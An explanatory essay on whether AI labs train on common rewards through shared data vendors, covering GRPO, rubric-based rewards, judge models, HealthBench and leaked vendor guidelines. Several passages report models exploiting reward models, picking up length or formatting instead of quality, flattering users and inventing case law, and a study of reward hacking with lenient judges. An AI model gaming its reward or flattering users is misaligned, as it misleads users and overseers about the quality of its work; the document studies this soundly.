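# Shared vendors of expert rubrics and reinforcement-learning environments: do AI labs train on the same rewards?

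## How rewards train a reasoning model, and what a shared reward would be

AI laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build a language model in two stages. First, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which produces the base model. The second stage, post-training, teaches the base model to do tasks such as answering questions, fixing software or filling in spreadsheets. In one part of post-training, the model learns to imitate good example answers. In the other part, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself, each attempt receives a numerical score called the reward, and training makes the kinds of attempts that received high scores more likely.

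Reinforcement learning needs a steady supply of tasks, each with a way to score the model's attempts. Since 2024, AI labs have bought a growing share of both from outside vendors. Some of these vendors, including Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, began by supplying hand-labelled data. Newer startups build simulated workplaces where models practise. Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people at such startups and at AI labs for the research group Epoch AI, report that a vendor may sell a product exclusively to one lab or to several. Competing models may therefore have learned from the same scoring rules. Whether they have, and whether this leads them to favour the same kinds of answer, depends partly on contracts and partly on how training works.

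### From a score to a changed model

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. The Chinese lab DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gave an unusually full account of how to train one. The loop runs like this:

1. Draw a batch of tasks, 32 at a time, for example competition maths problems.
2. Have the model attempt each one 16 times. The attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
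3. Run a grader over every attempt. For a maths problem the grader was a program that compared the final answer with the known one.
4. Compare the 16 rewards for the same problem with one another. Each attempt gets an "advantage", positive if it beat the group's average and negative if it fell short.
5. Adjust the model's weights (the billions of numbers inside it) so that the words in the better attempts become more likely and the words in the worse ones less likely. Then start again with the changed model.

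DeepSeek-AI ran this loop for 10,400 steps on a base model, without first training it to imitate worked solutions. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The comparison in step 4 has an exact form. If a group of $G$ attempts earns the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

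or, in words, the attempt's score minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. This is the group-relative advantage, and the method built on it is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Variants exist; one of them drops the division.

Suppose a model tries a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every score equals the mean, so no attempt has an advantage and the model does not change. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove that, with right-or-wrong rewards and $k$ right answers out of $G$,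 the update is the contrast between right and wrong attempts multiplied by exactly $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. That factor is largest when half the attempts are right and zero when all are right or all are wrong. Using a collection of about 216,000 maths problems with recorded solve rates, they calculate that 44% of groups of eight would produce no update.

Trainers and buyers both select tasks accordingly. The open training system in *DAPO* (2025) samples extra problems and discards those that all attempts pass or all fail. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model passes at least 2 or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

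It also means that the same task can be useful to one lab and not to another, because difficulty depends on the model. If one lab's model solves a task a third of the time and a rival's model solves it every time, only the first lab benefits from buying it. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) reports a related finding from small controlled experiments. Reinforcement learning succeeds only if the base model already has a reasonable probability of producing the desired behaviour, since behaviour that never appears among the attempts can't earn a reward.

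### Where the score comes from

The training loop is much the same whatever produces the reward. In the earliest method, the reward came from people's comparisons of answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired 40 contractors and had them rank different answers to the same request. OpenAI then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer the contractors would prefer, and used its output as the reward. Nobody had to write down what made an answer good. But a single preference combines every aspect of quality, as Wolfe points out in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, and the reward model may learn side features such as length or formatting instead of quality. The 2022 paper acknowledges that the procedure fitted the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly OpenAI's contractors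 and researchers. The concern that a small group of judges can shape a model is therefore older than the present vendors.

A verifiable reward is based on a mechanical check instead of a judgment of quality. The model puts its final answer to a maths problem in a box and a program compares it with the known answer, or it writes code and a program runs the tests. DeepSeek-AI used only such checks for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit learned reward models during long training. It still used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. It trained the helpfulness one on 66,000 pairs of answers, which were compared by DeepSeek's own earlier model instead of by people.

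Much professional work has no single final answer to check, so labs increasingly grade it with rubrics, which are lists of written criteria, usually weighted. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents them as a middle ground between a right-or-wrong check and a ranking of preferences. Rubrics can run to more than a hundred criteria. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a study from the vendor Handshake, uses tasks for junior investment bankers, such as building a merger model in a spreadsheet, and each rubric has between 67 and 128 criteria. People couldn't grade thousands of attempts against such long lists fast enough for training, so a language model, called a judge model, reads each attempt and decides whether it meets each criterion. Judge models have known biases. Wolfe lists, among others, a preference for long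 answers and for answers that the judge itself wrote.

An environment is the simulated setting in which a model acts, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program. A task is one assignment inside it, made up of a prompt and a grader. For example, the prompt might ask for a pivot table of revenue by region, and the grader would check the result against a reference solution. A spreadsheet environment can hold hundreds of tasks, but for software work an environment is often a single code repository with one bug to fix.

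*EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), from the vendor Surge AI, combines all the pieces. The environment is the support desk of a fictional computer-parts shop, with more than 2,500 records (customers, orders, warranties and so on) and 23 software tools. The model under training, GLM 4.6, made 16 attempts at each task, each in its own copy of the shop. A judge model checked the final reply from each attempt against criteria that experts had written. For example, one criterion required the reply to point out that the customer's power supply was too weak for the graphics card. The reward was the share of criteria met. After one pass through 1,000 tasks, the model fully solved 36.8% of 150 tasks it had not trained on, up from 25.4%.

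### What two labs could have in common

If two labs both buy from Surge, we can infer little about their rewards from that alone. There are four things the labs might share, and they could easily share one without the others.

Two labs might share an item, meaning that both use the same task, rubric or environment in training. If both train on the computer-parts shop, both models earn credit for spotting the weak power supply. They also inherit the same mistakes. *RubricCraft* (2026) notes that once a rubric becomes a reward, its defects become the target of training. If an expert forgot to penalise padding, training on that task won't discourage it in either model.

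Labs might instead share a convention, a common habit of judging what counts as good work that the same experts, instructions or quality checks carry into different products. The grading software that Dücker and colleagues built can include such a convention. Along with the criteria, the judge model receives "domain guidance", a statement of professional conventions written once for a whole environment. When the researchers switched the guidance on, the judge became slightly stricter across tasks, marking criteria as unmet 2.2 percentage points more often, with no measurable gain in overall accuracy. Two labs could buy entirely different banking tasks, each under an exclusive contract, and still train with the same added strictness if both sets of tasks used the same guidance.

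Two labs can write their own rubrics and have the same judge model apply them, or buy the same rubric and use different judges. The evidence on how much the judge matters is mixed. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained one small base model on medical questions five times, with identical rubrics but a different judge each time. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with rubrics by physicians, the five results ran from 0.296 to 0.339, against 0.257 before training, so the gap between judges was about as large as the gain from training with the weakest one. The models' habits diverged more than their scores. The share of answers reaching 4,000 characters rose from 4% before training to 97% with one judge, but only to 16% with another. But *QUBRIC* (2026) reports that three judges of very different size, applying the same rubrics, led to models of comparable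 quality. The two findings are compatible if quality scores are a poor guide to habits, as the answer lengths in Liu and colleagues' runs suggest. Habits matter more than scores for the question of common preferences, so a shared rubric can't simply count as a shared reward.

Finally, labs might aim at the same benchmark, a public test they use to compare their models. Mehta and colleagues publish scores on the computer-parts shop for models from ten developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. A lab that never bought anything from Surge could still build practice tasks that resemble that test, and its rewards would then move closer to Surge's idea of good support work.

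### When rewards agree

Under the group-relative method, an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with its peers on the same prompt, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Two graders can therefore give different marks and still train a model in the same way. Suppose one lab's grader gives four attempts at a memo 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and a second lab's more generous grader gives them 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The advantages are identical. A third grader that gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 has the same average as the first but pushes the model in the opposite direction. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that a judge that gives every attempt in a group the same score adds nothing to the ranking, and that multiplying all the scores by a positive number adds nothing either.

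Two or more labs have a common reward signal when their rewards give higher scores to attempts with the same traits more often than independent graders would. A trait is any feature that differs between attempts, such as length, the number of caveats, or whether the model looked up the order before replying.

The comparison with independent graders is needed because graders would agree on some things even without a shared vendor. Any two labs that check arithmetic will reward the same answers, and any two doctors will mark down a lethal dose. People also agree a good deal on whether work meets a rubric's criteria once the rubric is written. The two investment bankers who separately judged each criterion for Dücker and colleagues gave the same verdict 92% of the time. Rubrics can differ largely in which criteria they include and how much each one weighs. About a sixth of the criteria in those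 banking rubrics concern fonts, colours, alignment and layout. Another bank's experts might have cared less about layout and more about a short covering note. If vendors do create a common signal, we should look for it in choices like these, since competent graders working independently would not all have made the same ones.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

The argument that models will end up wanting the same things because labs use the same suppliers combines three separate claims: that labs share vendors, that their rewards agree in the sense just given, and that their models come to prefer the same things. Here, a model "prefers" a kind of answer only in the sense that it produces or picks that kind more often when it could have given another, including on tasks unlike those it trained on.

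Labs can share a vendor and still train on different rewards. The vendor may assign different experts to separate projects, or a lab may reweight the rubric and use its own judge. A lab may also not use the product for rewards at all. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be "pretty hard to answer" how much customers used the firm's environments for reinforcement learning and how much they used them to produce good examples for models to imitate.

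Models can also differ when their rewards agree. They start from different base models and learn from different attempts. The training method matters too. In one comparison, Liu and colleagues kept the base model, the rubrics and the judge fixed and changed only whether training adjusted all the weights or a small set of added ones. The two models scored 0.296 and 0.295, but one wrote answers less than half as long as the other's.

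Models can also develop the same preferences without a shared vendor, for instance because their base models were trained on many of the same web pages. Similarity between models is therefore not yet evidence that their labs share a vendor, nor can we infer from a vendor's customer list alone that the customers' models are alike.

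## 2022 to 2024: from crowd workers comparing answers to hired experts

Competing labs were hiring from the same pools of workers before any vendor sold them a rubric. In early 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic each described training an assistant on people's judgments of its answers. Both had recruited some of those people through Upwork, a freelance marketplace. OpenAI recruited others through the data-labelling company Scale AI, while Anthropic got about 80% of its data from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. The two labs gave these workers very different instructions.

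### Whose taste the first rewards carried

OpenAI kept close control over its contractors' work. Ouyang and colleagues picked the contractors with a screening test, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. Each ranking covered between four and nine answers, and the reward model was trained on every pair of answers in it. OpenAI had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims, and the researchers suspected that this was partly why the finished model sometimes hedged on simple questions that had a clear answer.

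Anthropic took a looser approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Workers chatted with a model, saw two replies at each turn and chose the more helpful and honest one. Anthropic largely let them decide what "helpful" meant. It selected workers by spot-checking their writing, without checking whether their choices matched anyone else's. About 20 people produced most of the early data. Anthropic's researchers later found they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. The workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work, although Anthropic had told them lying isn't helpful.

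So even if the two labs shared some freelancers, OpenAI had workers judge answers by its specification, while Anthropic mostly let them use their own taste.

Ouyang and colleagues measured how much a reward model depends on which contractors a lab hires. They split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the choices made by contractors they had not learned from, against 72.4% for those they had. Most of what the models learned therefore carried over to other contractors. But all the contractors worked from OpenAI's instructions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of those instructions from tastes that most people share.

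An Anthropic experiment bears more directly on shared rewards. Anthropic split its comparison data in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, then trained an assistant against the first reward model and scored it with both. The two scores agreed fairly well until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model scored the assistant higher than the second did. The scores diverged even though the same workforce, following the same instructions, had produced both halves of the data.

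### Large suppliers with several customers

Scale AI started in 2016 and grew by labelling data for self-driving cars, among other things. Workers on its Remotasks platform drew boxes around stop signs and traffic cones. Edwin Chen founded Surge AI in 2020, after years at Google, Twitter and Facebook, where the labelled data he got from vendors had dismayed him. When ChatGPT set off a race to build chatbots, labs needed people to rate answers. Scale supplied much of this work and Surge became the other major provider, according to *Feeding the machine* (Dzieza and Field, 2025).

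Surge and Scale both served competing AI companies from early on. Surge began working for OpenAI in 2021 and for Anthropic in 2022, according to a profile by the business-research firm Contrary Research, which also lists Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral as clients. Scale's customers included OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. In 2024, Meta spent $150 million with Surge, whose total revenue reached $1.2 billion, compared with about $870 million for Scale.

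Vendors usually had a say in what counted as good, even when the customer wrote the rules. The chipmaker NVIDIA hired annotators through Scale for two public datasets, *HelpSteer* (2023) and *HelpSteer2* (2024). For the second, about 1,000 people in the United States followed guidelines that NVIDIA has published. NVIDIA and Scale filled gaps in the guidelines together as the work went on, such as whether ratings of an answer's coherence should take earlier turns of the conversation into account. Scale then had at least two people review each annotation. Scale and NVIDIA's researchers discarded about half of the annotations, so their checks also did a good deal to shape the dataset.

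*Safe RLHF* (2023), a project to train separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, used a similar arrangement. The researchers wrote the guides, but their vendor trained the workers and checked each batch first. A vendor that teaches many customers' guides to the same people could carry habits from one project to the next. Surge also has its own general checks. It tests applicants on work like the job itself, hides quizzes in projects and reviews answers by hand. In 2022 it relabelled a Google dataset of Reddit comments sorted by emotion and judged 30% of the original labels to be severely wrong. One labeller had labelled "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite" as love. Surge was advertising its own quality, but the example does show how much a label can depend on who the vendor hires.

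### Instructions for one lab

Leaks in 2025 exposed some of the instructions these workers received. Scale had managed projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open, including some marked confidential. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (2025) reports 85 exposed documents, including at least seven instruction manuals for Google. According to *New Documents Expose Meta's Complex AI Filters for Sensitive Content* (Asim BN, 2025), the files for Meta required workers to reject requests involving hate or sexually explicit content outright and to flag milder subjects, such as gender or youth issues, for more careful review. In a separate voice project for Meta, workers recorded themselves in playful or emotional tones, for instance as a wizard, but had to avoid sex, politics, violence and real people.

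xAI, another Scale customer, also kept its own staff of "tutors" to train its chatbot Grok. A training document told them to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture", as Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke* reports. xAI wanted Grok to differ from chatbots like ChatGPT on exactly these subjects. It could buy from the same company as Meta and Google and still reward different answers.

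The best-known leak from Surge is harder to interpret. Business Insider's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI* (2025) describes a spreadsheet of more than 120 websites that workers could use when helping to train Anthropic's models. Bloomberg, Harvard University and the *New England Journal of Medicine* were allowed, while a separate list banned sites including *The New York Times* and Reddit. Anthropic told Business Insider that Surge had made the spreadsheet without its involvement. If so, the vendor wrote these instructions, though they were specific to one lab's project. The list would be direct evidence of a shared convention if it had also appeared in a project for OpenAI or Google, but Business Insider connected it only with Anthropic.

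A second Surge document has no known customer. Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) describes 83 pages of safety guidance, last updated in July 2024. A chatbot should refuse to explain "how do I break into an office building?" but could answer "how do people break into office buildings?" in general terms, and it could never give medical advice. Workers were to mark claims about AI taking over the world as unrelated to safety. Surge said that the document was several years old and purely for internal research. If so, it is evidence of how Surge judged safety, but not of any lab's rewards. The medical rule was not universal, since a medical benchmark that OpenAI released gives a model credit for telling someone with an unresponsive neighbour to check for a pulse and perform CPR.

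The leaks are good evidence that one workforce can apply different standards for different customers. They are weaker evidence about how it judges the quality of everyday work, because most of the leaked rules cover safety, personality and sources, where a lab is likely to have a policy. A lab may have no policy on how long a covering note should be or whether a spreadsheet needs a summary tab, which leaves more to the habits of the vendor and its workers.

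### Why comparisons stopped being enough

Comparisons had a built-in problem: they get less informative as the model improves. The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) sets out. If answers A and B have the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If answer A scores 2 points higher than answer B, people should choose A about 88% of the time, and a handful of raters will usually be enough to identify the better answer. If the gap is only 0.1 points, they should choose A about 52.5% of the time, and it would take around 1,500 independent judgments of that pair to be reasonably confident that people preferred A.

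Meta ran into this with *Llama 2* (2023), for which it collected more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, each time using newer versions of its model to write the answers. As the versions improved, raters increasingly said that one answer was only negligibly better or that they were unsure, and they rated fewer answers "significantly better". In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta gave raters harder prompts as the model improved. Some raters also edited an answer to improve it. Meta ranked the edited version above the answer the rater had chosen, and the chosen answer above the rejected one, so the data included an answer better than either of the model's own.

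Harder prompts call for more knowledgeable raters. Someone without medical training can tell which of two replies is friendlier but can't reliably tell which gives the safer dose. It is also hard to check raters' work. *How Humans Help LLMs* treats each label as a random draw from the preferences of a population, so a rater who disagrees with the majority may be careless or just have a minority taste. A vendor that drops raters for disagreeing makes its data more consistent but may also narrow the range of tastes in it.

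Even after labs hired experts, reward models still picked up side features such as length and politeness instead of quality. Those features are easy to detect in any answer, whereas recognising a correct legal citation takes legal knowledge. As a result, according to Dzieza and Field, models learned tricks such as telling users they had made an excellent point, and answers trained on experts' judgments often just sounded more expert. Models that could pass bar exams could still invent case law.

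### Staffing agencies become data vendors

Some firms that later supplied experts began as recruiters. Turing was set up in 2018 to match companies with software developers. In 2022 OpenAI contracted it to help train Codex, a model that writes code, and Turing then moved from placing developers to selling AI training services.

Mercor took longer to move into this work. Kim (2026) recounts in *Mercor* that Brendan Foody, Adarsh Hiremath and Surya Midha founded the company in January 2023 after noticing that American startups struggled to find good engineers abroad. Their first client paid $500 a week for a developer, and Mercor kept about 30%. At first the founders matched people by hand, using WhatsApp and Google Sheets. Later that year they built an AI interviewer that questioned applicants on video for 20 minutes.

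In early 2024 Scale asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers. OpenAI, Anthropic and others were trying to teach their models to code, and Scale needed people who could produce the training data. The engineers soon complained to Mercor about missed pay, and Foody decided to work with AI companies directly instead of through Scale. Within a couple of months Mercor was working with the AI company Cognition, according to Felicis, a Mercor investor. Mercor was therefore supplying people for AI training more than a year before Meta bought a stake in Scale in 2025, although Contrary Research dates Mercor's change of business to after that purchase.

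Labs that buy from different suppliers may still get work from the same people, which bears on whether they train on common rewards. For a time, a lab that bought coding data from Scale was getting the work of engineers whom Mercor had recruited. If it later went to Mercor directly, it could have ended up with some of the same people under a different contract. Mercor's screening also carries over between customers. By early 2026, a physician who had passed its test of diagnostic reasoning did not need to qualify again for each similar project. Every lab that hires physicians through Mercor therefore gets more of whatever the test favours. This still falls far short of a shared reward, because each lab can give those physicians its own instructions.

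Surge had to change less, because the labs were already its customers. It had started with labelled datasets, and between 2022 and 2024 it added comparisons with written explanations, expert answers for models to imitate, and rubrics.

### From choosing an answer to writing down the standard

Suppose a user asks whether a tenant can end a lease early. In the comparison work of 2022, a rater read two answers and picked one. For a worked solution, a lawyer writes the answer and the model learns to imitate it. For a reasoning trace, the lawyer also writes down the steps, such as which clause to read first, what to do if it is ambiguous, and when to look up local law. For a critique, the lawyer explains what is wrong with an answer the model wrote, for instance that it relies on a repealed statute.

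These products overlapped in time. OpenAI's contractors were already writing example answers in 2022, and its first dataset of that kind covered about 13,000 prompts. Labs later changed who wrote the answers and how much of the writers' working they asked to see. Victor points out in *Automating Senior Software Engineers Will Take Longer Than OpenAI Says* that the internet is full of code but has little on how senior engineers get from a manager's broad idea to a finished program. A lab that wanted a model to learn this had to pay engineers to write it down.

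In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model. Dzieza and Field treat o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as the proof of concept for reinforcement learning on maths and coding problems, a method that needed only a few examples of how people had solved them. This made it more attractive for labs to buy problems and reliable ways to check the answers. Labs that had both had less need to pay people to demonstrate each solution.

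Demand for experts began before o1. OpenAI had gone to Turing two years earlier, and Scale's order for engineers came months before o1's release. But o1 changed which kind of expert work was most valuable. In coding, it was often a realistic task with tests. For legal memos and consulting reports, it was a rubric, and labs began to pay lawyers, consultants and other professionals to write them.

A rater in 2022 judged existing answers using the lab's instructions and a good deal of personal taste. A rubric's author has to write down what earns credit, and how much, before the model answers. In the lease example, the lawyer might give most of the marks for finding the break clause and a few for explaining the notice period in plain language. Because the criteria are in writing, engineers at the lab or the vendor can dispute and change them, as Kim notes. The lawyer's choices can still stay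 in the rubric if nobody objects.

Rubrics also stay useful longer than comparisons. Meta's raters compared answers from particular versions of Llama, and Meta collected new comparisons every week because the model kept changing. A rubric for the lease question can grade an answer from Llama, Claude or any other model, so a vendor that keeps the rights to it can sell it to more than one lab.

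## 2025: expert rubrics become rewards

In May 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a public test of how well models answer questions about health. It contains 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians wrote the rubrics for grading a model's reply to each one. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares a Chinese medical test with HealthBench, counts 48,562 criteria in those rubrics, with a median of 11 per conversation. OpenAI built HealthBench to measure models, but researchers elsewhere soon used similar rubrics, and sometimes HealthBench's own, to train them.

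### How HealthBench scores an answer

Each criterion in a HealthBench rubric is worth between −10 and 10 points. A positive criterion describes something a good answer does, such as telling the user to call an ambulance. A negative criterion describes a mistake. A judge model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it. If $w_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

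$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i > 0} w_i}$$

or, in words, the points earned, minus the points lost to mistakes, divided by the most points an answer could earn.

Suppose a rubric gives 8 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 4 for asking how long the symptoms have lasted, and −6 for recommending a drug without asking about allergies. An answer that recommends both calling an ambulance and taking the drug scores (8 − 6)/12, or about 0.17. An answer that only recommends the drug scores −0.5.

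OpenAI averages these scores over all the conversations and raises the average to zero if it is negative, according to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026). The version in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) instead raises each negative score to zero before averaging. This difference can greatly affect training. If four attempts score −0.5, −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, raising each to zero makes them equal, so under the group-relative method the model learns nothing about which was least bad.

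OpenAI also had physicians grade model answers to compare their verdicts with the judge's. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709, where 1 is perfect. Macro F1 averages the judge's accuracy on "met" and "not met" verdicts, so a judge can't score well by marking everything "met". Agreement between the judge and physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, about the same as agreement between physicians.

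The check covered only 34 criteria, which recur across many conversations. Most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reused the rubrics of 3,474 conversations to grade Google's AI search summaries, and about 85% of the criteria in those rubrics applied to only one conversation. The 0.709 therefore doesn't cover most of the criteria that a model's score depends on.

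### Scale turns the checklist into a reward

Rubrics come from educational testing, and until about 2023 AI researchers used them mainly to evaluate models, as Chen, Han and colleagues recount in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). In July 2025 researchers at Scale AI published a method for using them as rewards. Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of turning a rubric into a single number. In the explicit version, a judge model checks each criterion separately and the reward is

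$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$ and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The reward is the weight of the criteria met as a share of the total weight. With only one criterion, checked mechanically, this becomes the ordinary right-or-wrong reward for a maths problem.

The formula differs from HealthBench's because Gunjal and colleagues phrased criteria about mistakes positively, so an answer earns points for avoiding misinformation instead of losing them for including it. In the ambulance example, the answer that recommends the drug would score 8/18, or 0.44, instead of 0.17. But the scores of all answers to that question change in the same way (multiply the old score by 12, add 6, divide by 18), so the advantages stay the same.

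In the implicit version, the judge takes the answer and the whole rubric, including labels such as "Essential" or "Optional", and gives one overall rating from 1 to 10. This avoids setting numerical weights, but how much each label counts then depends on the judge.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, on about 20,000 science prompts. The model answered each prompt 16 times, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. The researchers compared their method with two simpler rewards, in which the judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. For one of these, the judge compared the answer with a reference answer.

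The implicit version did best. It beat the rating without a rubric by a relative margin of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Its lead over the rating with a reference answer was small. A single rubric used for every prompt did worse than rubrics specific to each question.

The 31% figure should be treated with some caution because GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers after training, so the trained model may partly have learned what that grader scores highly. The GPQA result is smaller but more reliable, since a multiple-choice answer is right or wrong regardless of the grader.

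### Two lawyers and one lease

For the tenant who wants to end a lease early, the lawyer might write three criteria. The answer should find the lease's break clause (5 points), explain the notice period in plain language (3 points) and tell the tenant to give notice in writing (2 points).

The model writes two answers, both of which mention written notice. Answer A finds the clause, but its explanation of the notice period is hard to follow, while Answer B explains the period clearly but misses the clause. A second lawyer accepts all three criteria but thinks advice is useless if the tenant can't understand it, so gives 3 points for the clause and 5 for plain language.

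| | Break clause | Plain language | Written notice | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lawyer's points | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Second lawyer's points | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

With the first lawyer's weights, answer A has an advantage of +1 and answer B has an advantage of −1, so training makes answers like A more likely. The second lawyer's weights swap the advantages, so training makes answers like B more likely instead.

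The conflict shrinks once the model finds an answer that suits both lawyers. Suppose a third attempt, C, finds the clause and explains the notice period clearly but forgets to mention written notice. It scores 0.8 with either set of weights. C now has the highest advantage under both rubrics, about +1.07, and the rubrics differ only in which of the other attempts is discouraged. Weights therefore matter most while a model has to trade one good quality against another. This may be why leaving out the importance labels did no harm in one of Gunjal and colleagues' tests, where the model scored 38.8% on HealthBench without them and 37.2% with them.

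Choosing a rubric's criteria takes judgement, just as weighting them does. If neither lawyer thinks of the tenant's deposit, an answer earns nothing for explaining how to get it back. If space is short, training may even teach the model to leave that explanation out.

A criterion's wording also affects how strict it is. "Explains the notice period" is easier to satisfy than "states the notice period in days and the date it starts". The lawyer may have meant the same thing by both, but the judge model can only apply the criterion as written.

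The reward also depends on the choice of judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a Scale AI study by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), compared five candidate judges with the majority verdict of three stronger models. On medical criteria, GPT-5 agreed with the majority 92.6% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 82.9% and a small Qwen model 61.9%. Nearly all of the Qwen model's errors gave credit for criteria that the answer hadn't met. The choice of judge can therefore determine whether answer B gets credit for a break clause it never mentioned, but the lawyer usually has no say in it.

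### What Meta bought from Surge

One vendor can supply much of a reward system, as Surge did for Meta's work on following instructions. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 1,645 prompts. Surge's experts wrote every prompt, along with a rubric of up to 20 criteria for each, and kept only prompts where a model had failed to follow at least one instruction. In one example, the user wants five to eight hikes in the Ozarks, from shortest to longest, each under a heading in bold, italics and underlining.

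Surge also provided the training prompts, but writing a rubric by hand for each would have been too slow. Meta instead collected several thousand rubrics from Surge's experts and trained its Llama 4 Maverick model to write similar ones. On prompts the model hadn't trained on, the F1 score for how well its criteria matched the experts' rose from 0.639 to 0.790, where 1 means that every criterion matches.

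Surge also supplied the training data for the judge. Its annotators marked answers against each rubric criterion and gave a reason for each verdict, and Meta trained another copy of Maverick on the results. The judge's agreement with human verdicts rose from 0.515 to 0.728, about level with OpenAI's o3-mini.

Meta then trained Maverick to follow instructions with a reward of 1 if the answer met every criterion and 0 otherwise. The share of AdvancedIF prompts on which it met all the criteria rose from 51.4% to 58.1%. Gains on outside tests were smaller. The model went from 37.4% to 40.3% on MultiChallenge, which tests long conversations, and from 89.9% to 90.0% on IFEval, where its score was already high. Surge's experts had written both the training prompts and the AdvancedIF test, so part of the larger gain could come from learning what those experts tend to ask for.

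Under an all-or-nothing reward, answers A and B in the two lawyers' dispute would both get 0. The weights would no longer matter, but either lawyer could make an answer fail by adding a criterion it didn't meet. When Meta used the share of criteria met as the reward instead, the overall result was worse, at 53.6%, but the result on instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation was better, at 64.4% against 56.4% with the all-or-nothing reward. Two labs could buy identical rubrics from Surge and still train models that are good at different things, just by combining the criteria differently.

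### What a professional rubric asks for

Criteria in law and finance are rarely as easy to check as whether a heading is bold. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), Scale recruited 182 professionals, who wrote 600 finance tasks and 500 legal tasks with 19,356 criteria in all. The legal experts had law degrees, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years' experience. When Scale published the tasks in November 2025, the best models scored only 0.39 on the hardest finance tasks and 0.37 on the hardest legal ones.

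In one task, a bank's treasurer asks how to keep enough liquid assets through a market shock without selling any in a hurry. An answer earns 10 points for giving at least three numerical early-warning triggers and 7 for explaining how to swap weaker collateral for stronger. Another treasury expert might have asked for two triggers, or given the most points to a clear recommendation.

Some of the judgement in these rubrics is Scale's own. Experts had to put each criterion in one of six bands, from "critically important" (8 to 10 points) to "critically detrimental" (−8 to −10), before choosing a number. Each criterion had to cover only one thing and have a yes-or-no answer. Scale also worked with experts to define categories for the criteria, including "Supplemental Insight" (relevant information beyond the main question) and "Risk & Ethical Disclosure" (including disclaimers where necessary).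 These categories may well lead experts to write criteria for extra material and caveats that they would not otherwise have thought of. If a vendor used the same template for every customer, it would be a shared convention, but PRBench shows only that Scale used its template for a public test.

### How far experts agree

Experts mostly accept each other's criteria. When Akyürek and colleagues asked professionals to review rubrics they hadn't written, the reviewers judged 93.9% of the criteria accurate, relevant and well constructed. But accepting a criterion is easier than thinking of it. The second lawyer accepted all of the first lawyer's criteria and still reversed the reward.

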